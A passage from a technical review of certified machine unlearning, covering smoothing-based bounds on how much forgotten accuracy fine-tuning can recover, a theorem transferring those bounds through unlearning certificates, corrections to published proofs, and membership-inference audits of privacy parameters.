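Other researchers have tested models with guarantees using membership inference, which looks for traces in the current model without trying to restore anything. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports attack scores of 51.3 and 54.4 for its certified image models in two settings, close to the retrained models' 52.1 and 55.8. Tu and colleagues attacked networks trained with differential privacy, which have an unlearning certificate even if the developer does nothing. The best attack's advantage, out of a possible 1, was about 0.03 at ε = 50 and 0.07 at ε = 600, although the theorem allows an attacker to succeed every time at those values. Even without differential privacy or unlearning, the best attack's advantage was only 0.41. Low scores from these attacks may therefore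 reflect weak attacks as much as thorough forgetting.

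## Bounding recovery under changes to the weights

A limit on absolute depth has to hold even for changes to the weights that no attacker has tried yet. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), which studies ownership marks meant to survive small changes to a model, notes that a direct bound of this kind is generally very hard to prove. Adding random noise to the weights makes the problem easier because the distribution of accuracies across many noisy copies shifts gradually as the weights they are centred on change, whereas a single network's accuracy can jump after a tiny change.

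Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, call their version of this technique quantile parametric smoothing. Zhang and colleagues use it in the first of their two theorems on the depth of forgetting.

### Quantiles of noisy accuracy

Let acc(w) be the accuracy of a model with weights w on some target data, such as the forget set. Let z be a noise vector with one independent Gaussian entry per weight, each with standard deviation σ. For any q between 0 and 1, define

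h_q(w) = the smallest t for which Pr[acc(w + z) ≤ t] ≥ q.

If h₀.₉(w) is 14%, at least 90% of the noisy copies have an accuracy of 14% or less.

The idea comes from work on protecting models from altered inputs. *Detection as Regression* (2020) adds noise to a picture many times and takes a percentile of an object detector's outputs, because a few extreme outputs can badly distort an average. The watermark paper moved the noise from the input to the weights. Wang and colleagues then applied the same method to the accuracy a model might regain.

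### The two bounds

Suppose somebody shifts the weights by a vector v of length at most η, the perturbation radius. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard Gaussian is at most x, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. For every such v,

h_q(w + v) ≤ h_q̄(w), with q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ),

h_q(w + v) ≥ h_q̲(w), with q̲ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − η/σ).

The right-hand sides involve only noise around the original weights, which a developer can sample. Measuring a somewhat higher quantile around the original model is enough to bound the 90% quantile around every shifted model at once.

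To prove the upper bound, let t = h_q̄(w), and let E be the set of weight vectors with accuracy at most t. Adding noise to w gives a weight vector in E with probability at least q̄. We then need to bound how far that probability can fall when the centre of the noise moves from w to w + v.

At the point w + x, the noise density centred at w + v divided by the density centred at w is

exp((v·x − ‖v‖²/2)/σ²).

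This ratio depends only on how far x extends in the direction of v, and it is smallest for the points furthest back. The set that loses the most probability therefore consists of everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to v. (This is an instance of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart.) Along the direction of v, the problem then has only one dimension. If the boundary lies a distance c ahead of w, the set starts with probability Φ(c/σ) = q̄. After a shift of length η, the boundary lies only c − η ahead, and the probability becomes

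Φ((c − η)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q̄) − η/σ) = q.

Any other set loses less probability, and a shorter shift reduces the loss. A noisy copy of the shifted weights w + v therefore still lands in E, and so has accuracy at most t, with probability at least q.

Wang and colleagues reach the same result through an equivalent lemma, which bounds how fast σΦ⁻¹(Pr[E]) can change as the centre moves. The lower bound follows from the same argument in reverse, using the set that gains the most probability.

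Neither bound requires any assumptions about the network, and the number of weights doesn't appear in the formulas. Both bounds also hold if accuracy is replaced by any other number computed from the weights.

Zhang and colleagues state that each bound holds with probability at least q for a single noisy model. This is correct for the upper bound, but the lower bound is guaranteed only with probability at least 1 − q. At η = 0, both bounds are the same quantile, so with q = 0.9, about 90% of the noisy copies fall below it and only about 10% fall above it, unless many copies tie exactly. A lower bound that holds for 90% of the copies has to start from q = 0.1.

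Zhang and colleagues read a low upper bound on the target data as a sign that the knowledge is hard to recover. They also suggest applying the bounds before unlearning, centred on the original model. They expect a model to be easier to unlearn if its neighbours have a low upper bound on the forget set and a high lower bound on the retain set.

### Computing a limit from samples

Nobody can calculate h_q̄(w) exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it:

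1. Draw n noise vectors, add each to the weights, and measure the accuracy of each noisy copy.
2. Sort the n accuracies from lowest to highest.
3. Consider a binomial count with n trials and success probability q̄. Find the smallest k for which this count is at most k − 1 with the required confidence, such as 99%.
4. Report the k-th smallest accuracy as the limit. If no k up to n works, issue no certificate.

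The k-th smallest accuracy is too low only if at least k of the draws fall below the true quantile h_q̄(w). Each draw does so with probability at most q̄, so a binomial distribution bounds the chance of that error. The formula printed in Wang and colleagues' paper sums the binomial probabilities up to k instead of k − 1, which would allow a certificate at any radius. Their tables have missing entries, which are consistent with the correct sum to k − 1.

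Wang and colleagues use n = 1,000, q = 0.9 and 99% confidence. For σ = 0.8 and η = 1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and η/σ is 1.25, so q̄ = Φ(2.53) ≈ 0.994. The chance that all 1,000 draws fall below the true quantile is 0.994¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.3%, so the largest accuracy drawn is a valid limit. The second largest would be too low about 2.3% of the time, which is more than the 1% allowed. At η = 0.1, q̄ is only 0.92, and roughly the 940th accuracy in ascending order is enough.

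With 99% confidence over the sampling, at least 90% of the noisy models around any shifted centre stay at or below the limit.

When even the largest draw isn't safe, the method has nothing left to report. This happens once q̄ⁿ exceeds 1%. For n = 1,000, q̄ can be at most 0.9954, and since Φ⁻¹(0.9954) is about 2.60, the largest certifiable radius is

η = (2.60 − 1.28)σ = 1.32σ.

This is 1.06 at σ = 0.8 and 0.33 at σ = 0.25. A higher q makes it smaller, with a maximum of 0.28σ at q = 0.99. More draws increase it slowly. The table keeps q = 0.9 and 99% confidence, and assumes one GPU hour per 1,000 draws, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues needed for CIFAR-10.

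| Largest certifiable radius | Draws needed | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32σ | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2σ | 8,900 | 9 |
| 3σ | 500,000 | 500 |
| 4σ | 72 million | 72,000 |

A developer who wants a larger radius will therefore usually raise σ, which requires no extra computation but damages the noisy copies more.

The limit also applies only to the data on which the developer measured accuracy. That is enough for judging whether a model can recognise the forgotten examples themselves, but to cover new examples of the same kind, the developer has to add a margin for sampling error. With 5,000 test examples, 1,000 draws and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 3.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues add 5 points because the formula in their experiments leaves out a factor of 2.

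### Results on unlearnable images

The measured values come from a different problem. Wang and colleagues wanted to let people protect photographs they publish online by adding the kind of perturbations that made images unlearnable in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The target accuracy is the accuracy on clean photographs, and the limit is meant to show how much of it an unauthorised user could regain. None of these classifiers had unlearned anything, because the perturbations had kept them from learning the content.

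The owner can't see an unauthorised user's classifier, so Wang and colleagues certify a surrogate classifier that they train themselves. They used ResNet-18 and compared two kinds of perturbation. Standard error-minimising perturbations make the training loss as low as possible, which leaves little to learn from the picture. Wang and colleagues' own perturbations do the same while Gaussian noise is added to the surrogate's weights during training. They aim to lower the accuracy of all classifiers with weights close to the surrogate's.

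The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.8 and η = 1. Guessing gives 10%.

| Perturbations | Surrogate training | Surrogate's own accuracy | Published limit | Limit without adjustment | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' | With weight noise | 10.6% | 13.72% | 14.40% | 15.31% |
| Standard | Ordinary | 14.7% | 9.02% | 13.74% | Over 85% |
| Standard | With weight noise | 10.0% | 15.17% | 15.17% | – |

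Wang and colleagues shifted the published limits as if all the surrogates had started from the same accuracy, to compare how much accuracy each certificate allows an attacker to gain. This subtracted 0.68 points for their own data and 4.72 for the ordinary surrogate. The shifted limits suit that comparison, but the theorem supports only the unshifted ones.

Without the offset, the ordinary surrogate has an accuracy of 14.68%, which exceeds its certified limit of 13.74% before any change to its weights. The theorem allows this because it covers noisy copies, and the surrogate itself contains no noise.

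To test the limits, Wang and colleagues ran recovery attacks on the surrogates with a fifth of the clean training photographs. The accuracy of their own surrogate rose from 10.68% to only 12.98%. They also trained it directly on the clean test photographs to approximate the best weights within the radius, which gave the 15.31% in the table. On the ordinary surrogate, the attack with training photographs reached nearly 60% within η = 2, and training on the test photographs reached more than 85%. These attacks used twice the certified radius, so they don't directly test the limit at η = 1. Still, that limit, just below 14%, didn't indicate how much accuracy could be recovered slightly further away.

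The results for CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1% accuracy, follow the same pattern. For Wang and colleagues' data, the published limit was 1.52% and the best accuracy under attack was 1.40%. For the ordinary surrogate, the published limit was 0.70%, or 1.38% without the offset, but the best accuracy under attack was 13.69%.

Certification took about one GPU hour for each CIFAR surrogate and 26.4 hours for 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Before that, creating the perturbations together with a surrogate that tolerates weight noise of 0.25 took around 40 GPU hours. At noise levels of 0.3 and above, training did not converge in the time available.

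### Typical noisy models and fine-tuned models

For every shift v within the radius, the upper bound holds for most, but not all, of the noise around the shifted weights w + v. An attacker who fine-tunes a model ends up at w + v itself, with no noise added, and the theorem does not limit the accuracy there.

A model with one weight shows the difference. Let w = 0, σ = 1 and η = 1, and suppose that accuracy is 80% when the weight is between 0.50 and 0.51 and 10% everywhere else. At q = 0.9, the required quantile is q̄ ≈ 0.989. The noisy weight falls in that interval only 0.35% of the time, so the certified limit is 10%. But an attacker who moves the weight to 0.505, well within the radius, gets 80% accuracy.

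A noiseless model becomes far less typical as the number of weights grows. In a model with d weights, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is almost exactly σ√d. For ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, this is about 830 at σ = 0.25, and nearly every draw falls within 1 of that length. At σ = 0.8 it is about 2,650. Recovery attacks move the weights by about 1. At σ = 0.25, the chance that a random draw lands within a distance of 1 of the noiseless model is about 1 in 10 to the power of 30 million. The certified limit would be the same even if every model that close classified the target data perfectly.

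Reducing the noise doesn't help, because the certifiable radius shrinks with it. With 1,000 draws and q = 0.9, the radius is at most 1.32σ, while a typical draw lies σ√d away. For ResNet-18, the certificate therefore describes models at least 2,500 times further away than the attacks it is supposed to limit. For a language model with seven billion weights, they are more than 60,000 times further away.

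This gap matters less in the work on watermarks, where the owner of a model can check a suspected copy by measuring its accuracy on a secret set of trigger images. Even if a thief has altered the weights, the owner can add noise to them and take the median accuracy. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* bounds this smoothed measurement, so its guarantee covers every change within the radius. In *Detection as Regression*, the defender also adds the noise, but to the picture. Someone trying to recover forgotten data, however, controls the model and has no reason to add noise to it.

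The dependence on σ also makes the limit hard to interpret. For the third surrogate in the table, the limit at η = 0.3 was 15.75% with σ = 0.25 and 11.18% with σ = 0.8. Each limit describes a different population of models, and the second population is worse at the task because its weights contain more noise. Neither limit covers every model within 0.3, so the developer can't publish the lower one as if it did.

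Enough noise ruins any network, so a developer could take a model that had never unlearned anything, choose a very large σ, and certify an accuracy limit close to the 10% expected from guessing on a forget set spread evenly over ten classes. A low limit can therefore mean either that the knowledge is gone or only that noise easily damages the network. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low limit as deep forgetting, which is justified only if something else rules out the second explanation.

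When the forget set is a single class, heavy noise can have the opposite effect. A badly damaged classifier may give the same label to every picture. It then scores 10% on a balanced test set of ten classes, but 100% on a forget set of airplanes if that label is "airplane". At q̄ = 0.994, this has to happen in only 0.6% of the noisy copies to raise the true quantile to 100%, even if the unlearned model can no longer recognize the class at all.

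### The case for the bound's relevance

Wang and colleagues recognise part of this problem, so they train their surrogates with weight noise to keep the noisy copies accurate enough to show what a good classifier could achieve. For the standard perturbations, this raised the published limit at η = 1 from 9.02% to 15.17%, and they consider the higher number the better estimate. Their strongest evidence also comes from a surrogate trained with noise, whose best accuracy under attack, 15.31%, was close to its limit. If noise of 0.25 per weight barely affects a network, a deliberate shift of length 1 plausibly barely affects it too. But that is an observation about a few surrogates, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it for others.

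The bound did not hold for classifiers trained in the usual way on the same protected photographs. One classifier's accuracy on clean pictures was 11.62%. The attack raised it to 72.37%, and training on the test pictures raised it to 99.55%. Wang and colleagues note that most of the accuracy comes back within a radius of 1, and they treat these classifiers as not covered by the certificate. An unauthorised user would probably train in the usual way, and most unlearned models were also trained without noise.

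Wang and colleagues also argue that the certificate can cover classifiers that other people train. They trained ResNet-18 ten times on their protected CIFAR-10 data, with different starting weights, example orders and random image changes. Corresponding weights varied across runs with a standard deviation of about 0.01. With σ = 0.25 and η = 1, the noise often moves a weight by up to 0.5 in either direction, so they conclude that the certified region includes the weights from separate training runs.

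This compares the weights one at a time, while the theorem concerns all of them together. Under noise of 0.25, a difference of 0.01 in one weight is common, but 11 million differences of about that size practically never occur together. Over the whole network, such differences add up to a distance of about 33 from the surrogate, which is well outside the radius of 1 but far less than the typical distance of 830.

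The paper also argues that no classifier is strictly excluded, because Gaussian noise gives every region of weights a nonzero probability. But the guarantee allows up to 10% of the noisy models to exceed the limit, and a group of classifiers with a vanishingly small probability fits easily within that 10%, however accurate they are.

Experiments with other kinds of training show that the limit does not apply to every classifier trained on the protected data. Plain training gave clean accuracies between 10% and 11% on three architectures, below the certified limits. Fast AutoAugment, which alters the training pictures in random ways, raised a classifier's accuracy to 35%. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause mistakes, raised it to 85%. Zhang and colleagues trained a ViT-Tiny on the same kind of protected data and reached more than 75%, compared with 78% on clean data.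 A ViT-Tiny has a different set of weights from a ResNet-18 surrogate, so the distance between their weights is undefined.

The bound can still be useful for unlearned models if the changes to the weights are random. A developer could use it to check that Gaussian noise of a known size, added to the released weights or to any point within η of them, will rarely bring forgotten knowledge back. Zhang and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous, and for this purpose it can be. It does not rule out deliberate recovery by fine-tuning, because certifying a limit of 14% at η = 1 does not show that every model within that radius stays below 14%.

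## Extending the bound to models from certified unlearning

The smoothing bound covers models whose weights are close to those of one model, but certified unlearning is random and produces different weights on every run. The second theorem of Zhang and colleagues is meant to avoid a new calculation for each run. The developer computes an accuracy limit once, around a fixed model, and the unlearning certificate then gives a minimum probability that the same limit holds for the model that unlearning produces.

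### The theorem and its proof

We call the fixed model the anchor and write its weights as ŵ. The natural choice is a model trained on the retain set. Let W_R be the weights from another retraining run and W_U the weights from unlearning. Both are random. Let B be the ball of weight vectors within distance η of ŵ, and let P be the probability that W_R falls in B.

The theorem states that the accuracy bounds computed around ŵ also hold around the unlearned model with probability at least

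e^(−ε)(P − δ),

or zero if this is negative. The proof starts from the certificate, whose inequalities hold for every set of models and therefore for the ball:

Pr[W_R ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[W_U ∈ B] + δ.

The left side is P, so rearranging gives Pr[W_U ∈ B] ≥ e^(−ε)(P − δ). An unlearned model inside the ball differs from the anchor by a shift of at most η, so the smoothing bound applies to it.

The first inequality in the paper's proof has e^(−ε) where e^ε should be. If the set contains every possible model, both probabilities are 1, and the printed inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^(−ε) + δ, which is false at ε = 1 for any small δ. The next line of the proof has the correct sign, so the result doesn't change.

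The theorem's wording also needs a correction. It assumes that the unlearned model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the anchor, which literally means that unlearning must return exactly the anchor's weights with probability at least 1 − δ. No method that adds Gaussian noise does that. The proof works if the certificate compares W_U with W_R, as above.

With P = 0.95 and a negligible δ, the bound transfers with a probability of at least 86% at ε = 0.1, 35% at ε = 1 and 5% at ε = 3. When it transfers, it covers only a share q of the noisy copies. At q = 0.9, the overall probability that a noisy copy of the unlearned model stays within the limit is therefore only guaranteed to be at least 77%, 31% and 4%, respectively.

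### A stronger version

The corrections and objections from here on are not in the paper. They rest on the arithmetic shown, and no published critique of the theorem seems to exist.

The formula makes poor use of the certificate. Suppose every retrained model falls in the ball, so that P = 1. The theorem then guarantees only 37% at ε = 1, although an unlearned model could hardly ever fall outside without giving itself away. The certificate's other inequality, applied to the models outside the ball, gives

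Pr[W_U ∈ B] ≥ 1 − e^ε(1 − P) − δ.

The developer can use whichever result is higher.

| P | ε | Published formula | Other inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 86% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 35% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 5% | no guarantee |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 36% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 5% | 80% |

At ε = 1, the second formula is better whenever P exceeds 73%.

Both formulas give probabilities that apply before anyone has looked at the unlearned model. Once the developer has its weights, measuring their distance from ŵ takes almost no time. If the distance is at most η, the smoothing bound applies without any help from the certificate. If it is larger, the developer can repeat the smoothing calculation around the unlearned model itself, which takes about one GPU hour for a CIFAR-10 classifier. (Discarding the model and running unlearning again until one lands in the ball would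 change the distribution that the certificate describes.)

The theorem could therefore save work mainly for someone who has to vouch for many unlearning runs without inspecting each one. Those runs would also have to delete the same data, because a different deletion request leaves a different retain set, which changes the distribution of retrained models and may change P.

### Leaving room for a recovery attack

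Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for noisy copies of the unlearned model after a further shift of up to η. The proof doesn't support that, because it allows the unlearned model to be anywhere in the ball. The distance between the two models may already equal the radius, which leaves no room for a further shift.

A model with one weight gives a counterexample. The anchor is at 0, with σ = 1, η = 1 and q = 0.9, and accuracy is 80% when the weight is above 2.3 and 10% otherwise. About 98.9% of the anchor's noisy copies have 10% accuracy, which is just enough to certify a limit of 10% at η = 1. An unlearned model at 1 is in the ball, and 90% of its noisy copies have 10% accuracy, as the certificate guarantees. But if an attacker shifts that model by 1, to 2, only 62% of its noisy copies stay at 10%, and the other 38% reach 80%.

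The repair is to add the two distances. If the unlearned model may be up to r from the anchor and the attacker may move it by up to s, the final position is at most r + s from the anchor. The developer must therefore compute the limit at

q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + (r + s)/σ),

with P now measured for a ball of radius r.

This makes certification require much more compute. With σ = 0.8, q = 0.9 and 1,000 draws, the largest certifiable total is about 1.06. If the distance between models uses 1 of that, only 0.06 remains for recovery. Allowing 1 for each would take about 59,000 draws, or roughly 59 GPU hours at the same speed. The repaired limit still applies only to noisy copies.

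### Why few retrained networks fall in the ball

The other problem is that P may be practically zero. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate it. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' ten training runs of ResNet-18, whose weights differed by a total distance of about 33. For two runs to end within a distance of 1 of each other, their weights would have to differ by about 33 times less than usual across the whole network.

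Using the average of many runs as the anchor would help a little, because each run is about 23 from the average if the runs vary independently. Enlarging the ball to a radius of 33 would require smoothing noise of about 25 per weight with 1,000 draws. That much noise would destroy the network, and we would learn nothing about forgetting from the resulting limit.

Plain distance exaggerates how different two networks are, because reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing the outputs. The smoothing bound is the same around every reordered copy of the anchor, because the noise treats all weights alike. The developer could therefore replace the single ball with a ball around each copy and count a retrained model if it lands in any of them. The certificate allows this because it holds for every set. Experiments would be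 needed to tell whether this raises P noticeably, since networks from different runs may remain far apart even after the best reordering.

The noise added for the certificate spreads the models further apart. In certified noisy fine-tuning, the comparison model goes through the same noisy steps as the unlearned one. At the noise level of about 1.1 per weight from the earlier worked example, a single step moves a network of 11 million weights a distance of more than 3,600. The ordinary fine-tuning that follows may restore accuracy, but it is not guaranteed to bring separate runs back to the same weights.

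A small ε therefore helps the transfer in one way and hurts it in another. It brings e^(−ε) closer to 1, but it also requires more noise, which pushes models out of the ball. Consider a method that adds Gaussian noise once, after an update whose error is at most Δ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise vector for d weights has a typical length of

4.84 · Δ√d / ε,

and P is close to 1 only if the radius is somewhat larger than that. The table gives the result for a convex model with 100 weights, Δ = 0.01 and a ball of radius 1 around the exact retrained weights.

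| ε | Noise per weight | P | Published formula | Better of the two formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.097 | 69% | 42% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 0.081 | 99.95% | 55% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.048 | nearly 100% | 37% | nearly 100% |

The change between ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.6 is abrupt because the length of a noise vector varies little when there are many weights. Almost all the models lie outside the ball until the typical length drops below the radius, and then almost all lie inside.

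A larger model needs a far more accurate update. For ViT-Tiny, which has 5.5 million weights, Δ would have to be below 0.00009 for a ball of radius 1 at ε = 1. A shared starting point can keep training runs close together, but Dolgova and Stich used a distance of 0.25 for this network, and hiding that distance takes about 2,800 times more noise than a ball of radius 1 allows.

P is most likely to be high when a model has few weights, all runs end near the same point, and the update is accurate enough to need little noise. A linear classifier on top of a frozen public network could meet all three conditions, because its convex loss has a single minimum if training penalizes large weights.

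*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) describes the extreme case, a method with no randomness, and proves that the method's unlearned model is identical to the retrained one, even when people choose their requests after seeing earlier models. P is therefore 1 at a radius of zero.

But in these settings the developer hardly needs the theorem. A deterministic method produces one model, which the developer can certify directly. If the method adds noise once, the developer knows the noise distribution and can calculate how often the unlearned model will be near its noiseless weights. With those weights as the anchor, this calculation gives the probability without using ε.

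Changing the shape of the ball might extend the theorem to larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest using different amounts of smoothing noise in different layers, since some layers tolerate more than others. The smoothing bound still holds if each component of a shift is divided by the amount of noise in that direction, which stretches the ball where the noise is larger. P would rise if retrained models differed mainly in directions that tolerate heavy noise.

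There is also evidence that the direction in which unlearning moves the weights affects relearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models, argues that moving far from the original weights doesn't by itself make forgetting robust. It proposes measuring whether unlearning has changed the weights that matter most for the forget set while avoiding those that matter for the retain set. The transfer theorem uses Euclidean distance, which counts every weight equally.

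### Applying the certificate directly to recovery

The certificate also applies to sets other than the ball. For the set G of models that resist a given recovery attack, it gives the limit of e^ε p + δ derived earlier, where p is the attack's success rate on retrained models. This limit doesn't involve distances between models, so two retrained networks that both resist the attack count in the developer's favour even if they are 33 apart. The transfer theorem would guarantee nothing for the same networks if P were close to zero.

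The direct argument also works when G is the set of models with a smoothing limit of t at recovery distance s. If the developer has proved that limit for the whole ball, every model in the ball belongs to G, so the probability that a retrained model belongs to G is at least P. It may be much higher, because models outside the ball can have the same limit. Applying the certificate to G therefore gives a guarantee at least as strong as applying it to the ball, for any requirement that can be proved for the whole ball. The ball gives the developer a way to prove that some retrained models meet the requirement without testing each of them.

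The two routes also produce different kinds of guarantee. The ball gives an absolute limit, such as 14% accuracy for 90% of the noisy copies within a stated distance. A reader can interpret this limit without knowing how well a retrained model would do, but it doesn't cover the noiseless models that an attacker would normally produce. Applying the certificate to a recovery attack covers those models and any method of attack, but gives only a limit relative to a retrained model.

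Turning the relative limit into an absolute one requires attacking many retrained models, and estimating P also takes many. To show with 95% confidence that P is at least 95%, the developer would have to choose the ball's anchor beforehand, then retrain 59 models and find that all of them are inside the ball.

### The missing value for an unlearned model

Zhang and colleagues list "non-vacuous formal guarantees" for certified unlearning among their contributions, but they report no computed depth limit for any unlearned model. They also don't show that the transfer probability is above zero for any network they studied. No later version of the paper or follow-up with such a value seems to have appeared by December 2026.

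In the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues suggest another way to connect certificates with depth. They conclude from the noise formula for certified fine-tuning that, with the noise and other settings fixed, the number of steps T is proportional to 1/C₁, where C₁ is the limit on gradient length. They infer that a smaller C₁ requires more steps, and propose varying T to test how easily a small change in the weights can undo the protection of unlearnable data.

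The formula doesn't support this relationship. In the earlier worked example, with noise of about 1.1 per weight, the certificate needs 100 steps. Halving C₁ reduces that to about 90, because smaller gradients can create only a smaller gap for the noise to hide. The number of steps also comes from worst-case limits that the developer sets, so it can't by itself measure how deeply a particular network has forgotten something.

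A first experiment could use a linear classifier on features from a frozen ResNet-18. With 512 features and ten classes, it has 5,130 weights. If a Newton step comes within 0.001 of the retrained weights, a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ needs noise of about 0.005 per weight, or about 0.35 in total length. A ball of radius 0.4 would contain nearly every retrained model. A smoothing limit computed at a total distance of 1 would leave a distance of 0.6 for a recovery attack.

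The developer would compute that limit on the forget set at several levels of smoothing noise. They would also report the same noisy copies' accuracy on retained data, to separate forgetting from damage caused by the noise. The original model, which hasn't unlearned anything, would serve as a control and should have a clearly higher limit. Recovery attacks within a distance of 0.6 would show how much accuracy a noiseless model can regain. Using Zhang and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10 (60 passes at a learning rate of 0.01 on a tenth of the target class's clean photographs) would make the results easier to compare.

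Text models could go through the same test. Wang and colleagues have already computed a smoothing limit for a small recurrent network trained on protected text from SST2, a sentiment dataset. The limit was 61% at η = 1, compared with an accuracy of 52% at η = 0.

For a whole network, the developer should start by retraining a few models, adding any noise that the certificate requires, and measuring the distances between them. If the models are as far apart as Wang and colleagues' ten runs, the transfer theorem will give no useful guarantee, and the developer would do better to compute the smoothing limit around the released model.

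## Checking certificates in practice

A certificate is a theorem about an algorithm, but the model a developer releases comes from a program that may not meet the theorem's conditions. The developer may have set a constant too low, which can happen when the bounds on gradients and curvature are estimated from samples. The program may approximate an inverse Hessian that the theorem assumes is exact, or round its results. It may also add the wrong amount of noise, as the settings listed for Koloskova and colleagues' experiments do. Too little noise tends to make a model more accurate, so ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake.

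### Auditing ε with membership inference

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar and colleagues published an audit that uses membership inference to put a lower limit on a method's true ε. It works as follows:

1. Set aside a pool of examples and divide it into m equal batches.
2. Choose half of the batches at random, train on them together with the retain set, and then unlearn them. The other half never enters training.
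3. Guess from the unlearned model which batches it was trained on, skipping uncertain ones if necessary.
4. Repeat with new random choices and count the correct guesses.

To prepare, the auditor runs training and unlearning many times, knowing which examples each run uses, and records how confidently the resulting models classify each example in the pool. For each example, the auditor fits one bell curve to the confidence of models that trained on it and unlearned it, and another to the confidence of models that never used it. The auditor then guesses which group a new model belongs to by checking which curve better fits its confidence. Badly fitting curves make the guesses worse and the limit lower, but the limit remains valid.

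If unlearning were exact, about half the guesses would be right. Suppose instead that a method satisfies the definition with some ε and δ = 0. The models from any two choices are both within a factor of e^ε of the same reference, so they are within e^(2ε) of each other. There are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, and the auditor's chance of naming the right three is at most

e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 19).

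This is 5% at ε = 0 and 28% at ε = 1. An auditor who succeeds far more often than 28% of the time can therefore reject ε = 1.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, with a pool of 4,500 photographs drawn either at random or from classes that hardly appeared in the retain set. They also tested a network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with a pool taken from 33 speaking roles. The table gives the lower limits on ε at 95% confidence.

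| Method | CIFAR-100, random pool | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style step | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Alternating descent and ascent | 100 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Certified noisy fine-tuning with weight clipping | 0 | 0 | – |

The limits for rewind-to-delete, the other certified method tested on the classifier, were also small. Under the audit's formula, a limit of 142.5 means that about 71% of the auditor's 3,000 guesses per run were right. Only a little information leaked about each photograph, but ε covers the whole forget set, so the leaks add up.

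The Newton-style step comes from Zhang, Dong and colleagues. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute its high limit to a proof that requires a convex loss. The theorem for neural networks described earlier doesn't need convexity, but it does require a cap on the weights and far more noise than the 0.001 per weight used in the audit. The result therefore shows this implementation had no valid certificate, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. Raising the noise to 0.005 cut the limit to 28.5 and test accuracy from 51% to 42%. At 0.01, the limit fell to 0.2 and accuracy to 19%.

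### What a low audited ε leaves open

The audit tested the certified and heuristic methods differently. For the heuristic methods on CIFAR-100, each batch was a single photograph, while the certified methods had only six batches of 750. Even if the auditor had named the right three batches in all 100 runs, the limit would have been only about 3.2. The audit therefore could not have contradicted the claimed values of 10 and 100,000 among the settings for noisy fine-tuning.

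Batch size affected the heuristic methods too. The highest limit for gradient ascent was 90 with single photographs and 1.3 with nine batches of 500, so part of the gap in the table may come from the test itself. Sarmasarkar and colleagues chose large batches for the certified methods because noise hides the influence of small ones. In a version of noisy fine-tuning with too little noise for a certificate, reducing the batch size from 750 to 100 lowered the limit from 0.11 to 0.007.

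The theorem for rewind-to-delete requires full-batch training. This produced an original model with only about 4% accuracy, so there was little for unlearning to remove.

Convex models allow a stronger audit, because the auditor can work directly with the weights and use the certificate's δ. For Sekhari and colleagues' Newton method on a model with one weight, the audited ε was 0.3 when the certified ε was 5, and 2.3 when it was 100. Much of this gap comes from the proof's loose error limit, since the Newton step's actual error was 22% of that limit. In a logistic regression, the actual error was 0.003% of the limit, and the audit found nothing.

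The audit of neural networks assumes δ = 0, but certificates based on Gaussian noise need a positive δ. These methods have no finite ε at δ = 0, so an audited value slightly above the claimed ε would not refute the certificate. Allowing a positive δ adds a term to the auditor's formula that grows with δ times the number of possible answers. With 3,000 guesses about 4,500 photographs, the number of possible answers has about 2,000 digits, so any realistic δ makes the limit useless. With six batches there are only 20 possible answers, so a δ of 10⁻⁵ would hardly matter.

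Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a program returned the original model unchanged once in every 1,000 runs, an audit with 100 runs would have about a 90% chance of missing it. However strong the attack, an audit tests only the datasets and deletions the auditor tried, while a certificate has to hold for every possible dataset and deletion.

### Certifying the released weights

A developer can instead calculate a guarantee for the exact weights it is about to release. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) calls this an executable certificate. Some unlearning methods already require a quantity, such as the residual in Newton-step removal, to stay below a limit. For these methods, the check calculates an upper bound on that quantity for the actual weights, rounding every intermediate result in the unfavourable direction.

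For other methods, the check bounds the distance between the released weights w and the exact retrained weights w_R, without computing w_R. In ridge regression, w_R solves the equation Hw_R = B, where H and B are sums over the retained examples, with the penalty included in H. If P is an approximate inverse of H, then

w_R − w = (I − PH)(w_R − w) + P(B − Hw).

If the matrix I − PH stretches no vector by more than a factor a < 1, and the last term has length at most ρ, then the released weights are within ρ/(1 − a) of the retrained ones. For example, a = 0.1 and ρ = 0.009 give a distance of at most 0.01. For other strongly convex losses, dividing the length of the gradient at w by the smallest curvature gives a similar bound. Either bound can replace Δ in the noise rule, as long as the developer fixed the noise level beforehand.

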